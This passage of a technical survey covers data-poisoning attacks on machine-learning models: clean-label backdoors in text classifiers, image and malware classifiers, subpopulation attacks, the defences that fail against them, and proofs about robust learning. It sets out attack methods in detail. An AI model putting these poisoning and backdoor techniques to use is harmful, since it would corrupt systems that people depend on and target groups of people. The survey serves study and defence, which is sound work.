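Correct labels cause the same problem for attacks on text classifiers, because a model can learn to label a film review full of praise "positive" without using the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, kept the same triggers and looked for better texts to put them in. The attacker trains a surrogate model and calculates the probability it gives to the correct label of each text in the target class. Low probabilities mark the texts that are hard for the surrogate to classify.

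The researchers tried three selection rules. Suppose the surrogate gives three positive reviews probabilities of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.53 of being positive. The "Minimum" rule starts with the review at 0.03, which the surrogate rates as almost certainly negative. "Below50" starts with the one at 0.48, just below the boundary between negative and positive, and "Above50" starts with the one at 0.53, just above it. The researchers combined these rules with four kinds of trigger: an inserted sentence, inserted rare words, a fixed sentence structure and a biblical style of writing. They tested the combinations on film reviews and on posts that might contain hate speech.

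The Minimum rule generally worked best. It raised the success rate well above that of random selection, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean texts. In many settings, it also made these simple triggers more effective than BITE, a correct-label attack that gradually inserts words already associated with the target class. Texts chosen using one transformer model also worked well against others, so the attacker does not need to know exactly which model the victim will use.

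The attacker in this study can read the whole labelled training set before choosing which texts to use, but someone who posts a new, confusing review can't know in advance whether a labeller will mark it as positive. The texts most useful for the attack may also be the ones whose labels are hardest to predict.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, studied a case in which labelling comes after the poisoning. In active learning, developers save money by asking people to label only the inputs that the current model classifies with the least confidence. The attacker, who can see this model, adds a trigger to images of the target class and alters them until the model's confidence is very low. This makes developers more likely to select the poisoned images and the network more likely to learn the trigger. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time when the attacker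 poisoned 0.5–1% of the unlabelled images.

The experiments used the datasets' original labels in place of labels from human annotators. The more effective of the two triggers was Barni and colleagues' sine wave, with a strength of 50 levels out of 255, five times the checkerboard's limit on CIFAR-10. The result therefore depends on annotators giving the expected label to images with fairly strong stripes.

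Developers can also enlarge a small dataset with generated images. Each new image takes the label of the photograph it is based on, so the attacker may have no labeller to deceive. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing pixel triggers worked much less well on such images than on photographs. To explain this, they added a trigger to both kinds of image and measured a clean network's confidence in the true label. In one dataset, it averaged 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for generated images. By the reasoning behind Turner and colleagues' attack, a network relies less on the trigger when the image remains easy to classify.

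Their attack puts the trigger into the image generator's internal representation instead of the finished pixels. The generator, Stable Diffusion, starts from a noisy representation $z_t$ and turns it into an image step by step. The attacker changes the representation partway through,

$$z_t'=(1+w)\,z_t+b,$$

and uses a surrogate to find values of w and b that make the resulting image look like the target class to a classifier. Xiang and colleagues report an average improvement of 46.43% in attack success over earlier methods. The attacker needs much more access than someone who posts pictures online, including control of the generation process and a surrogate with the victim's architecture. The explanation also fits one dataset better than the other. For photographs of pets, the confidence was 0.29 before generation and 0.30 after it, so it can hardly account for a large difference in success.

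### Files from outsiders

Severi and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, studied an attacker who adds a trigger to harmless files and submits them to the services from which security companies collect training data. Because the files are harmless, "benign" is the correct label. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files and may then pass malware that contains it. The researchers designed the trigger using methods that estimate how much each feature of a file contributes to a classifier's decision.

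A trigger of this kind could protect any malware that carries it, which gives defenders more opportunities to notice the backdoor. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), Yang and colleagues observed that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's programs, so they designed a trigger that works only in combination with characteristics of the attacker's own malware family. This attack is source-specific, like the one that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, and it was harder for existing defences to detect than a general trigger. In both studies, the attacker supplies files and others label them, but the method still depends on those labels being correct.

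### Whether correct labels always make an attack weaker

Researchers often describe clean-label attacks as weaker than dirty-label ones. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a study of defences, reaches this conclusion about Turner and colleagues' GAN-based attack, which achieved 61% success on pictures of clothing and 93% on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the target class poisoned. A fair comparison must use the same number of poisoned examples and train the victim in the same way.

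Saha and colleagues compared their hidden trigger with the method of Gu and colleagues, which uses a visible trigger and false labels. They reported the accuracy on source images with the trigger. There are only two classes, so the attack's success rate is 100% minus this accuracy.

| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, visible trigger | 44.5% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
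| True labels, hidden trigger | 39.5% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between pairs of classes, which is about 15 percentage points. The two attacks perform alike because the victim trains only the last layer, which receives features instead of pixels. A hidden-trigger poison has nearly the same features as a source image with the trigger, but carries the label of the target class. Although that label correctly describes what a person sees in the image, the last layer receives almost the same training example as it would from a triggered source image with a false label.

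When the victim trains the whole network, the same trigger works clearly better with false labels than with true ones. In CIFAR-10 tests by Turner and colleagues, 75 images with false labels were more effective than 1,250 images with true labels that were unaltered apart from the trigger. Making the correctly labeled images harder to classify closed much of this gap, but with 75 of these images, the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time for only half the classes.

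Reported figures can exaggerate how much more data an attacker must poison when the labels are correct. Barni and colleagues compare the 20–40% of images they poison with the 1–4% that attacks with false labels need. But their 20–40% is a share of one digit class, equal to 2–4% of the whole training set. If the 1–4% is a share of the whole set, which they do not specify, the two ranges overlap.

The choice of trigger can matter more than the label. On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard with 20 correctly labelled images did far better than BppAttack, the weak dirty-label attack mentioned earlier, with about 500 poisoned ones. A clean-label attack can therefore be stronger than a dirty-label attack, even with fewer poisoned images. But Yang and colleagues do not compare their checkerboard with the same pattern under false labels, so their results do not show that an attack is just as strong with true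 labels.

Correct labels also limit which images the attacker can poison. An attacker who can use false labels can choose from all of the roughly 129,000 images in IN-100, while one who needs correct labels can use only the 1,300 images of the target class or new images that a labeller would put in that class.

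## 2020 onward: attacks on a subpopulation

A trigger attack works only if the attacker can add the trigger to the input at test time. Malware authors can do this with their own files, but someone who wants a hiring filter to reject a certain kind of applicant does not write the applications. The subpopulation attack, which Jagielski and colleagues published in 2020, suits attackers who do not control the input because it needs no trigger.

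The attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot read, change or remove the ones already there, and does not know the model's parameters. The attacker has other data from the same distribution, called auxiliary data, and enough computing power to train a surrogate model on it. In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows the victim's architecture. Someone who posts material online for a crawler to collect could meet most of these conditions, but this attacker also chooses the labels of the added examples.

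### Choosing the group

The attacker needs a group that the model can misclassify without making many other errors. Jagielski and colleagues tried two ways of finding such a group. One, FeatureMatch, uses annotations, such as the recorded age and race of people in photographs, and selects everyone with a certain combination of them. It suits an attacker who already has a group in mind.

ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the auxiliary data and records where each input lies in the model's feature space. The attacker then reduces each position to a few numbers and runs k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters, each with a centre. The attacker picks one cluster, and any future input closer to that cluster's centre than to any other counts as a member of the group.

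Attacks do more damage to groups found by clustering features than to groups found by clustering raw pixels, because the network already represents the members of a feature cluster similarly, which makes it easier to change its predictions on all of them together. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a small network, the average target damage (the rise in error on the group) across the five worst-hit groups was 18.7% when k-means clustered raw pixels and 32.7% when it clustered features from the last layer.

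Varying the number of clusters between 50 and 400 made little difference. But very large groups make the fall in overall accuracy easier to notice, and with 400 clusters some groups did not appear in the test set. Clusters do not always match a category that a person would name. In a set of face photographs, one cluster contained mainly older white men, and another mixed bearded men with darker-skinned men.

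### How much poison the attack uses

To make the poison, the attacker takes members of the group from the auxiliary data, gives them all the same false label and adds them to the training set. The attacker chooses the false label that produces the highest loss on these examples.

Jagielski and colleagues measure the amount of poison relative to the size of the group, not the whole dataset. If the training set contains m members of the group and the poisoning rate is α, the attacker adds αm examples. Their CIFAR-10 experiments used 25,000 training images, and the five worst-hit groups in the larger network had about 181 members on average. For a group of that size, the numbers of added examples are as follows.

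| Poisoning rate α | Clean examples of the group | Poisoned examples | Poison relative to the clean training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 181 | about 90 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 181 | 181 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 181 | 362 | 1.4% |

At rate 1, the poison is a tiny share of the dataset, but half of the examples from this group carry a false label. An inspector would probably miss the false labels in a random sample of images but would see them at once when looking at this group.

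### Results on images, text and census records

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets: UTKFace, face photographs from which the model predicts gender; IMDB, film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative; and UCI Adult, US census records from which the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

They tried a smaller and a larger model on every dataset except the census data. For CIFAR-10, the smaller model is a small network trained from scratch, and the larger is a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained in every layer. For faces and reviews, "smaller" and "larger" refer to how much of the same pretrained network the victim retrains. The table gives results for ClusterMatch, averaged over the five worst-hit groups.

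| Data and model | Average group size | Target damage, rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Collateral damage, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 121 | 16.3% | 32.7% | 48.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 181 | 29.4% | 61.6% | 62.7% | 1.3% |
| UTKFace, smaller | 48 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 33.5% | 0.3% |
| UTKFace, larger | 38 | 24.4% | 38.5% | 43.2% | 2.9% |
| IMDB, smaller | 171 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 6.1% | −0.3% |
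| IMDB, larger | 136 | 3.5% | 12.9% | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| UCI Adult | 45 | 19.1% | 34.3% | 36.7% | 1.4% |

These results are for the worst-hit groups and are not typical. For the larger CIFAR-10 model at rate 1, target damage was 74% in the worst of about 100 groups and averaged 61.6% over the worst five and 51.8% over the worst ten, so groups six to ten averaged only 42%. Chance can also inflate the highest results, since each group has only about 100 of the 10,000 test images. The worst cases matter for an attacker who does not mind which group suffers and can search for a vulnerable one on a surrogate, but an attacker who wants to harm a particular group cannot rely on causing that much damage.

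FeatureMatch, which lets the attacker specify the group, usually did less damage. On faces grouped by race and age, target damage averaged 14.0% over the five worst groups at rate 1 and 19.2% at rate 2. In the census data, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at rate 2. In the face dataset, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60% at all three rates, which suggests that the group had very few test images.

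Collateral damage of 1.3% applies to almost all inputs, so it can account for most of the added errors. In a test set of 10,000 images, an average-sized group among the worst five would contain about 72. The attack would add about 45 errors in that group and about 130 among the other images. Some of the 130 may come from ordinary variation between training runs, as the negative figure for film reviews shows. Still, the attack is precise only in that members of the group are far more likely than other inputs to be misclassified because of it.

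The subpopulation attack did more damage when the victim retrained more layers. Feature collision, which targets a single input, did less, because retraining corrected the flaws that its poison exploited. A subpopulation attack uses ordinary inputs with false labels, and a network with more trainable layers can fit those labels more closely.

ClusterMatch works much better when the attacker knows the victim's architecture. At rate 1, target damage in the five worst groups of the larger CIFAR-10 model fell from 61.6% to about 16% when the attacker formed clusters with a different network, ResNet-50. Adding more poison did not help, as the result was almost the same at rates 0.5, 1 and 2. This is probably because inputs that cluster tightly in one network are more spread out in another. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the attacker benefits from knowing the architecture but does not strictly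 need to.

The attacker can also alter the pixels of the poisoned images, which need not resemble the originals because their labels are already false. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on ten groups of faces at rate 1, against a victim who retrained only the last layer. Target damage averaged 8.4% with false labels alone. It rose to 15.5% when the attacker adjusted the pixels using gradients from a single simulated training step, and to 38.6% with the influence functions of Koh and Liang. The single-step method took about 40 seconds per attack, while influence functions took 5.4 hours. When the victim retrained every layer, the single-step method was less effective than false labels alone, and influence functions were too slow to run.

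### A proof that the attack must work on some learners

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that certain learning algorithms cannot resist the attack. Suppose that the data fall into k separate groups, that there are two classes, 0 and 1, and that the learner knows which group each input belongs to. It gives every member of group i the same answer and considers only the labels of that group's training examples. To make as few errors as possible on those examples, it picks the majority label:

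$$f(i)=\arg\max_{y\in\{0,1\}}\ \big|\{\,j:\ x_j \text{ is in group } i \text{ and } y_j=y\,\}\big| .$$

With n training examples, the smallest group has at most n/k members. The attacker adds a copy of every member with the opposite label. The group now has as many 0s as 1s, and the learner cannot determine from the data which labels are original. The theorem states that n/k poisoned examples are therefore enough to make the learner return its original classifier with probability below one half. However, the copies only produce a tie, so a group whose original labels all agree may need one more poisoned example.

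The groups are seldom equal in size, and a rare one takes fewer poisoned examples to attack. If the smallest group makes up a share w of the distribution, fewer than 2wn poisoned examples are very likely to suffice. With 1,000 training examples, five groups and w = 1%, the attacker needs about 20 instead of the 200 given by n/k. Jagielski and colleagues put the probability that this is enough at over 99.3%. The standard form of the inequality they use gives a lower bound of about 96%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

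*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama et al., 2024) extends the result from the smallest group to any group. Its attacker changes existing labels instead of adding examples. For a group that makes up a share γ of the population, the paper shows that changing 2γn of the n training labels is enough with high probability. But such a group has only γn members on average, so this budget usually covers every label in the group, even though changing just over half of them would be enough.

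Earlier theory suggests that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some very large linear models classify each group separately in this sense, and there is some evidence that neural networks do too. Jagielski and colleagues doubt that the theorem fully describes practice. At rate 2, false labels in the group outnumber true ones two to one, so a learner that followed the majority would misclassify every member, but no group's accuracy fell to zero in their experiments.

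The proof also assumes that nobody checks the data. Developers with a varied, carefully labelled set of examples could measure the model's errors on each group and notice the attack. But they would need to know which groups to check, and collecting such a set takes a lot of work.

### Defences that look for unusual examples

Jagielski and colleagues tested several defences, since a real defence does not have to work against every possible learner. TRIM trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and repeats. SEVER removes examples whose gradients stand out. Jagielski and colleagues gave both defences the exact number of poisoned examples to remove, which no real defender would know. Target damage changed as follows for the four worst-hit groups of faces at rate 2, with only the last layer retrained.

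| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| 2 | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| 4 | 24% | 26% | 18% |

TRIM completely repaired the first group and slightly harmed the fourth. A smaller experiment shows how TRIM can do harm. Jagielski and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on three groups of 20 examples each and added 30 poisoned examples to one of them. The poisoned examples outnumbered that group's correctly labelled ones, so the model learned the false labels. The correctly labelled examples then had the highest loss, and TRIM removed them instead of the poison, which strengthened the attack. On film reviews, TRIM did not reduce the damage to the smaller model and reduced the damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

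Two other defences, designed for trigger attacks, look for unusual sets of examples in feature space. Activation clustering found all the poisoned faces in the worst-hit group at rate 1, but it also removed a quarter of the training set. Target damage fell only from 22.2% to 18.8%, and collateral damage was 3.8%. Spectral signatures, which scores how far each example's features differ from the rest, removed 15% of the training set and caught 45% of the poison, but target damage rose to 29.0%.

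Film reviews were even harder to defend. Spectral signatures again removed 15% of the training set but caught only 13.3% of the poison, slightly less than expected from random removal. Target damage stayed at about 50% under both defences. The poisoned reviews are normal members of the group except for their labels, so methods that look for unusual inputs have little to detect.

### Why some groups are easier to attack

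In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why some groups are much more vulnerable than others. They measured how many poisoned examples, as a share of the clean training set, were needed to make a model misclassify at least half of a group. Their attack is stronger than adding randomly chosen members of the group, because the attacker designs both the inputs and the labels to steer training towards a particular faulty model. All the victim models were linear SVMs.

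On the census data, the researchers attacked 2,736 groups of people who earned at most $50,000. Two of these groups consisted of women in clerical jobs and were similar in size, and the model classified both without error before the attack. The groups differed only in recorded relationship status. The attack needed poison equal to 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 examples) for women listed as "not in family" and 2% (roughly 310) for women listed as "unmarried". The researchers' interactive companion, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, gives a wider gap, with 1,490 poisoned examples for people who had never married and 281 for divorced craft and repair workers.

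Neither the size of a group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted these differences well. The best predictor was how much worse a model must do on the clean data if it is to fail on the group:

$$\Delta=\min_{h\,:\,h \text{ is wrong on at least half of the group}}\ L(h;D)\;-\;L(f_{\text{clean}};D),$$

where L is the loss on the clean training set D. Rose and colleagues estimated it from a collection of faulty models. A small value means that the model can get the group wrong at little cost to its performance elsewhere.

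Suppose 100 examples of class A lie on a line, 25 each at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, with class B at 5 and beyond. The classifier labels everything left of a single dividing point as A and everything right of it as B. Training places that point where it gives the fewest errors on the training data.

To attack the group at 4, the attacker adds examples at 4 with the false label B. The classifier loses 25 correct answers if it moves the dividing point to the left of 4, so it does this once there are 26 poisoned examples. To attack the group at 2, the attacker has to get the dividing point past the groups at 3 and 4 as well. The classifier then loses 75 correct answers, 50 of them outside the group, so the attacker needs 76 poisoned examples.

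Rose and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two-dimensional test data. Groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack, but neighbouring points protected those in the middle, one of which took more than 800 poisoned examples to attack. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily or the labels were noisy.

If the classifier on the line can label each position separately, it can assign B to position 2 without changing its other predictions, so 26 poisoned examples are enough for the middle group too. A flexible model therefore lets an attacker target more groups with few poisoned examples. Gupta and colleagues tested this in 1,626 poisoning runs on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. They compared models of similar design but different sizes and changed labels within groups defined by annotations. Their poisoning rate is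 the ratio of false to true labels in the group, so at a rate of 2 they changed two-thirds of its labels.

At rate 2, average target damage on census records was 89% higher in relative terms in the largest model than in the smallest. The relative increase was 45% on comments and 22% on celebrity data. At rate 1, model size made no difference on the celebrity data. These results are clearer evidence about the effect of size than the comparison by Jagielski and colleagues, whose larger and smaller models also differed in how much of the network the victim retrained.

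Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. For example, 314 of the roughly 269,000 training comments were non-toxic and annotated as mentioning Buddhists. The attack did 2% target damage to this group in the smallest language model and 82% in a model near the middle of the size range. For large groups, model size made almost no difference at high poisoning rates, because the attack changes enough labels to shift even an inflexible model. The attack did little damage to the smallest groups in any model, averaging 4% on comments and 9% on celebrities.

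The theorem, in which the smallest group is the easiest target, assumes a learner that gives every member of a group the same answer. A network may instead memorise a few dozen mislabelled comments without applying their labels to other comments of that kind. This difference could explain why the finding that small groups are hard to poison seems to conflict with the theorem.

The finding also seems to conflict with that of Rose and colleagues, who found no clear link between vulnerability and size. This may be partly because the two teams measured poison differently. Rose and colleagues measured the amount needed for a fixed result, while Gupta and colleagues fixed the rate, so a larger group received more poison. At rate 2, they would change about 210 labels in the group of 314 comments and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541, where the average damage was higher.

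Damage also depends on whether the group's defining attribute appears directly in the input. For groups that made up about 3% of the training set, target damage in the largest models reached 80% on census records, where the input lists sex and education. It was about 35% on comments and 25% on celebrity images. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a group is harder for a model to separate when the model has to infer the attribute from pixels.

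### What remains when the labels are honest

All of these attacks on groups use false labels. If an honest labeller labelled the images that Jagielski and colleagues' attacker adds, those images would only support the right answer, and the proof would fail for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues' attacker only changes labels, so honest labelling would prevent the attack entirely. Recent work still uses false labels. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), malicious code inside the training system recognises members of a group, such as green cars, and overwrites their labels.

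An attacker limited to true labels might still benefit from choosing which examples to submit. In a selection of census groups of similar size, Rose and colleagues found that low earners were easier to attack if many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000. Real records of such high earners would correctly have the label the attacker wants. Their attacker could choose any label, so they did not test this restriction.

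Jagielski and colleagues' closest evidence on clean-label attacks comes from an experiment with Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack on single inputs. They aimed it at 30 CIFAR-10 images at once. In 24 attacks, the 30 images came from one ClusterMatch cluster within a class, and in another 24 they were random images from one class. The attacker altered 500 correctly labelled training images by up to 16 levels per pixel. On average, the poisoned networks misclassified 13.4% of the clustered targets and 7.2% of the random ones, or about four images out of 30 compared with two.

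Much of this advantage comes from one attack, which succeeded on 95.1% of its clustered targets. The best attack on random targets succeeded on 30.0%. Without these two attacks, the averages are about 10% for clustered targets and 6% for random ones.

A cluster is therefore somewhat easier to attack than a random set, but the experiment does not show damage to unseen members of the group. Jagielski and colleagues measured success on the same 30 images that the attacker designed the poison for, so the poison may have changed the network's answers on those images without affecting the rest of the cluster. In their attacks with false labels, they did check for wider damage by designing the poison on some members and testing it on others. They criticise an earlier attack on photographs of green cars for omitting this check.

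They ran a similar experiment with Koh and Liang's influence functions, altering one training photograph to attack 30 pictures of dogs. The five most successful attacks on pictures from a cluster worked on an average of 60% of them, compared with 24% for the five most successful attacks on randomly chosen pictures. Here too, they scored the poison on the same pictures they had used to design it.

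Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did test unseen members of a subpopulation in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, the study of car views and bird species described earlier under a different title. Given 20 photographs of one species, their version of gradient matching succeeded on 51% to 71% of other photographs of that species, depending on the network. The original loss from Witches' Brew succeeded on 14% to 60%. Correctly labelled poison can therefore make a model misclassify inputs of a targeted kind, even ones the attacker has never seen.

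This is still an easier task than attacking a group within the training data. The target birds come from a separate collection, so CIFAR-10 may contain few or no photographs of the species. In the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, the poison had to overcome dozens or hundreds of correctly labelled members of the group. The success rates were also measured only on the chosen species, so they do not show whether the attack left predictions for other birds unaffected, as a subpopulation attack should.

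Chen and colleagues limit the method to groups whose members look alike. They found that the amount of poison affects success more when the target is a species than when it is a single car. Gradient matching also needs inputs that the attacker can change in small steps. This is possible with pixels but generally not with census entries or words, so the result does not carry over directly to the other kinds of data on which attacks with false labels worked.

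## 2021 onward: what can be proved about correctly labelled poison

The attacks described so far were tested on particular networks and datasets. Learning theory can prove that some learners resist all correctly labelled poison, including untried attacks, and that for some tasks no learner can resist it all. These proofs rely on assumptions that real neural networks often don't meet.

### The attackable rate

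Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, consider a learner that chooses from a fixed collection of rules, called a hypothesis class, such as all straight lines that divide a plane in two. They assume the true rule h* belongs to the class, which theorists call the realizable case. The learner receives m random training examples, all labelled by h*. The attacker knows h*, the training examples and one test input x. The attacker can add any number of correctly labelled examples but cannot change or remove the existing ones.

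An input is attackable if some set of correctly labelled additions makes the learner misclassify it. For a learner A that makes no random choices and a clean training set S, the attackable rate is the share of test inputs for which such a set P exists:

$$\text{atk}(S)=\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some correctly labelled } P \text{ gives } A(S\cup P)(x)\neq h^*(x)\big].$$

The attacker may use different poison for each input, so an attackable rate of 100% means that the attacker can pick any input and make the learner fail on it, not that one poisoned model gets everything wrong. The rate is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add no poison. Blum and colleagues call a class robustly learnable if some learner, given enough examples, can, with high probability, bring the attackable rate below any chosen level ε, whatever the true rule and the distribution of the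 data.

### Two learners on an interval

In an example based on theirs, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule labels one interval positive and everything else negative. The true rule labels everything negative, so its interval is empty. The training set has four negative examples, at 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Any interval that fits between two neighbouring examples agrees with these data.

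Suppose the learner picks the longest such interval. On the clean data it picks the one from 0.15 to 0.5 and misclassifies 35% of inputs. An attacker who wants it to misclassify the input 0.55 can add negative examples in every gap except the one containing 0.55.

| Gap between examples | Length | Negative examples added | Longest piece left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.075 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.088 |
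| 0.5 to 0.6 (contains the target) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.067 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.067 |

After the attacker adds eight correctly labelled examples, the longest gap is around the target, and the learner labels 0.55 positive. The attacker could do the same to any input outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. Yet the overall error rate has fallen from 35% to 10%, so a developer monitoring accuracy would see an improvement.

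Another learner picks the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, or labels everything negative if there are none. When the true interval is empty, the attacker has no true positive example to add, so this learner never makes a mistake. When the true interval is not empty, poison can only correct the learner's errors. For example, if the true interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the positive training examples run from 0.35 to 0.6, a new positive example can only extend the learner's interval towards the true limits, and a new negative example changes nothing. The learner's attackable rate therefore equals its ordinary error rate, which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m.

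Both learners fit their training data perfectly, but several rules can fit the same correct examples, and the attacker can steer which of them the first learner chooses. If a learner always fits its data, an attack on an input can succeed only if the rules that fit the clean data disagree about that input. When every rule labels inputs positive from some point onwards, the rules that fit the clean data disagree only between the last negative example and the first positive one, so any learner that fits the data is fairly safe.

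The shortest-interval method also works for other classes, such as rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The learner labels an input positive only if every rule that fits the data does. Blum and colleagues show that this is safe for any class in which the overlap of two positive regions is itself the positive region of some rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attackable rate is at most ε once the learner has

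$$m=\frac{21d+16\ln(3/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can label three points positive, negative, positive in that order. For rectangles d is 4, so about 15,000 examples are enough for an attackable rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

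### Overall error and the error on a group

Correctly labelled poison can do little to the overall error rate of a learner that always picks a rule from the class that fits all its data, called an empirical risk minimiser. The rule it picks after poisoning must still fit the m clean examples. A standard theorem bounds the error of all rules that fit m random examples at once, so it makes no difference which of them the attacker steers the learner towards. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, prove that the expected error stays below a constant times

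$$\frac{d}{m}\log\frac{m}{d},$$

however many correctly labelled examples the attacker adds.

They also show that not every good learner has this guarantee. The one-inclusion graph algorithm has nearly the lowest possible error on clean data, but it relies on the test input and the training examples being interchangeable. They no longer are when an attacker chooses the poison after seeing the clean examples. With as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the attacker can force an expected error of 1/4, even in a class of VC dimension 1. Blum and colleagues had already found a safe learner for every class of VC dimension 1, so the error is due to the algorithm rather than the task. The algorithm keeps its low error if the attacker has to choose the poison without seeing the clean examples.

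The guarantee on overall error also limits the damage to a group. This is simple arithmetic and not a theorem from either paper. Suppose the poisoned model has a total error rate of at most e, and the group makes up a share p of all inputs. The group's errors alone contribute p times its error rate to the total, so

$$\text{error on the group}\le \frac{e}{p}.$$

If e is 1%, the error rate is at most 2% for a group that makes up half of all inputs and at most 10% for a group that makes up a tenth. For groups of 1% or less, including a single input with a negligible share of the distribution, the bound allows every member to be misclassified. In the interval example, the poisoned model is wrong on the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.6 and nowhere else, so e and p are both 10% and the group's error reaches the limit of 100%.

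Replacing e with the bound of Larsen and colleagues gives a constant times $d\log(m/d)/(pm)$, where pm is the expected number of clean training examples from the group. The bound therefore protects a group when the clean data contain many more than $d\log(m/d)$ of its members. This protection disappears with false labels, because under the impossibility theorem for subpopulations, about one false label per clean member is enough.

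False labels also let an attacker damage overall accuracy permanently. In the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985 and Kearns and Li later analysed, each training example has probability η of being replaced by an input and label of the attacker's choice. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the known result that if η is at least ε/(1 + ε), no learner can reduce its error to ε for any nontrivial class, however many examples it has.

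This limit can be derived by considering two rules that disagree on a share ε of inputs. Clean examples from that region make up (1 − η)ε of the training data. The attacker can use all the corrupted examples to copy these clean ones with reversed labels. If η = (1 − η)ε, or equivalently η = ε/(1 + ε), the two rules fit the data equally well and the learner cannot determine which is true. With 1% of the data corrupted, an error of about 1% is unavoidable. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several such models the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error. Correctly labelled poison creates no such bound for a learner that always fits its data. Its error goes to zero as the clean data grow, even if the attacker adds far more examples than the developers collected.

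### Straight boundaries

Single inputs are much harder to protect. Blum and colleagues prove that linear rules, which separate two classes with a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions.

In three dimensions, the proof places the inputs on a sphere. The true boundary cuts the sphere in a circle, and all clean inputs lie on this circle. The true rule labels the circle positive and one side of it negative. The attacker picks a target on the circle and draws a second circle of the same size on the negative side, touching the first only at the target. The attacker then adds as many examples from the second circle as there are clean examples, all correctly labelled negative.

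The learner has two mirror-image circles with opposite labels and cannot determine which one the clean data came from. Two mirror-image rules fit the data and give the target opposite labels. Averaged over the possible true rules, any learner mislabels the target half the time. More clean data would not help, because the attacker can always add an equal number of examples from the second circle.

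This construction puts every clean input exactly on the boundary. Real data may leave a margin, an empty strip of width γ between the classes. Blum and colleagues show that a margin makes linear rules robustly learnable. Their learner divides the space into small cells and gives each input the label of the training examples in its cell. For inputs in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, they give a sufficient number of examples as

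$$m=\frac{(2/\gamma)^n}{\varepsilon}\Big(n\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

With a margin of 0.5 and 95% confidence, limiting the attackable rate to 10% takes about 920 examples in two dimensions and about 177 million in ten. Cells of the paper's size can reach across the boundary, so poison inside the empty strip could give one cell both labels. Halving the cells solves this but requires even more examples. In two dimensions, a better method uses binary search to find the boundary's direction, and the data it needs grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of 1/γ.

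In high dimensions, no learner can avoid the exponential growth. For a margin of 1/8 and more than 256 dimensions, Blum and colleagues construct distributions on which the attackable rate stays above ε unless m exceeds

$$\frac{e^{(n-1)/128}}{192\,\varepsilon}.$$

For an attackable rate of 1/16, the bound is about 200 examples in 1,000 dimensions, but about 2.2 billion in 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The distributions are built to be hard, so the bound does not mean that photographs of that size need 2.2 billion examples.

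Support vector machines can need exponentially many training examples to resist even an attacker who adds just one. In many dimensions, random inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so there may be no training example close to the target. The attacker adds one correctly labelled input from just across the boundary. It is closer to the target than any clean example of the target's class, so the machine mislabels the target. Feature collision works much the same way in feature space.

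### A limited number of poisoned examples

If the attacker can add at most t training examples, every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. Blum and colleagues split the training data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, train a rule on each block and take a majority vote. Certified defences also split the data and take a vote.

When t = 10, there are 101 blocks, so the vote on an input is wrong only if at least 51 of the rules are wrong. At most ten blocks contain poison, so at least 41 of the wrong rules must come from clean blocks. If each rule trained on a clean block is wrong on 1% of inputs, then at most about 2.5% of inputs can have 41 such rules wrong at once, and only these inputs can be attacked.

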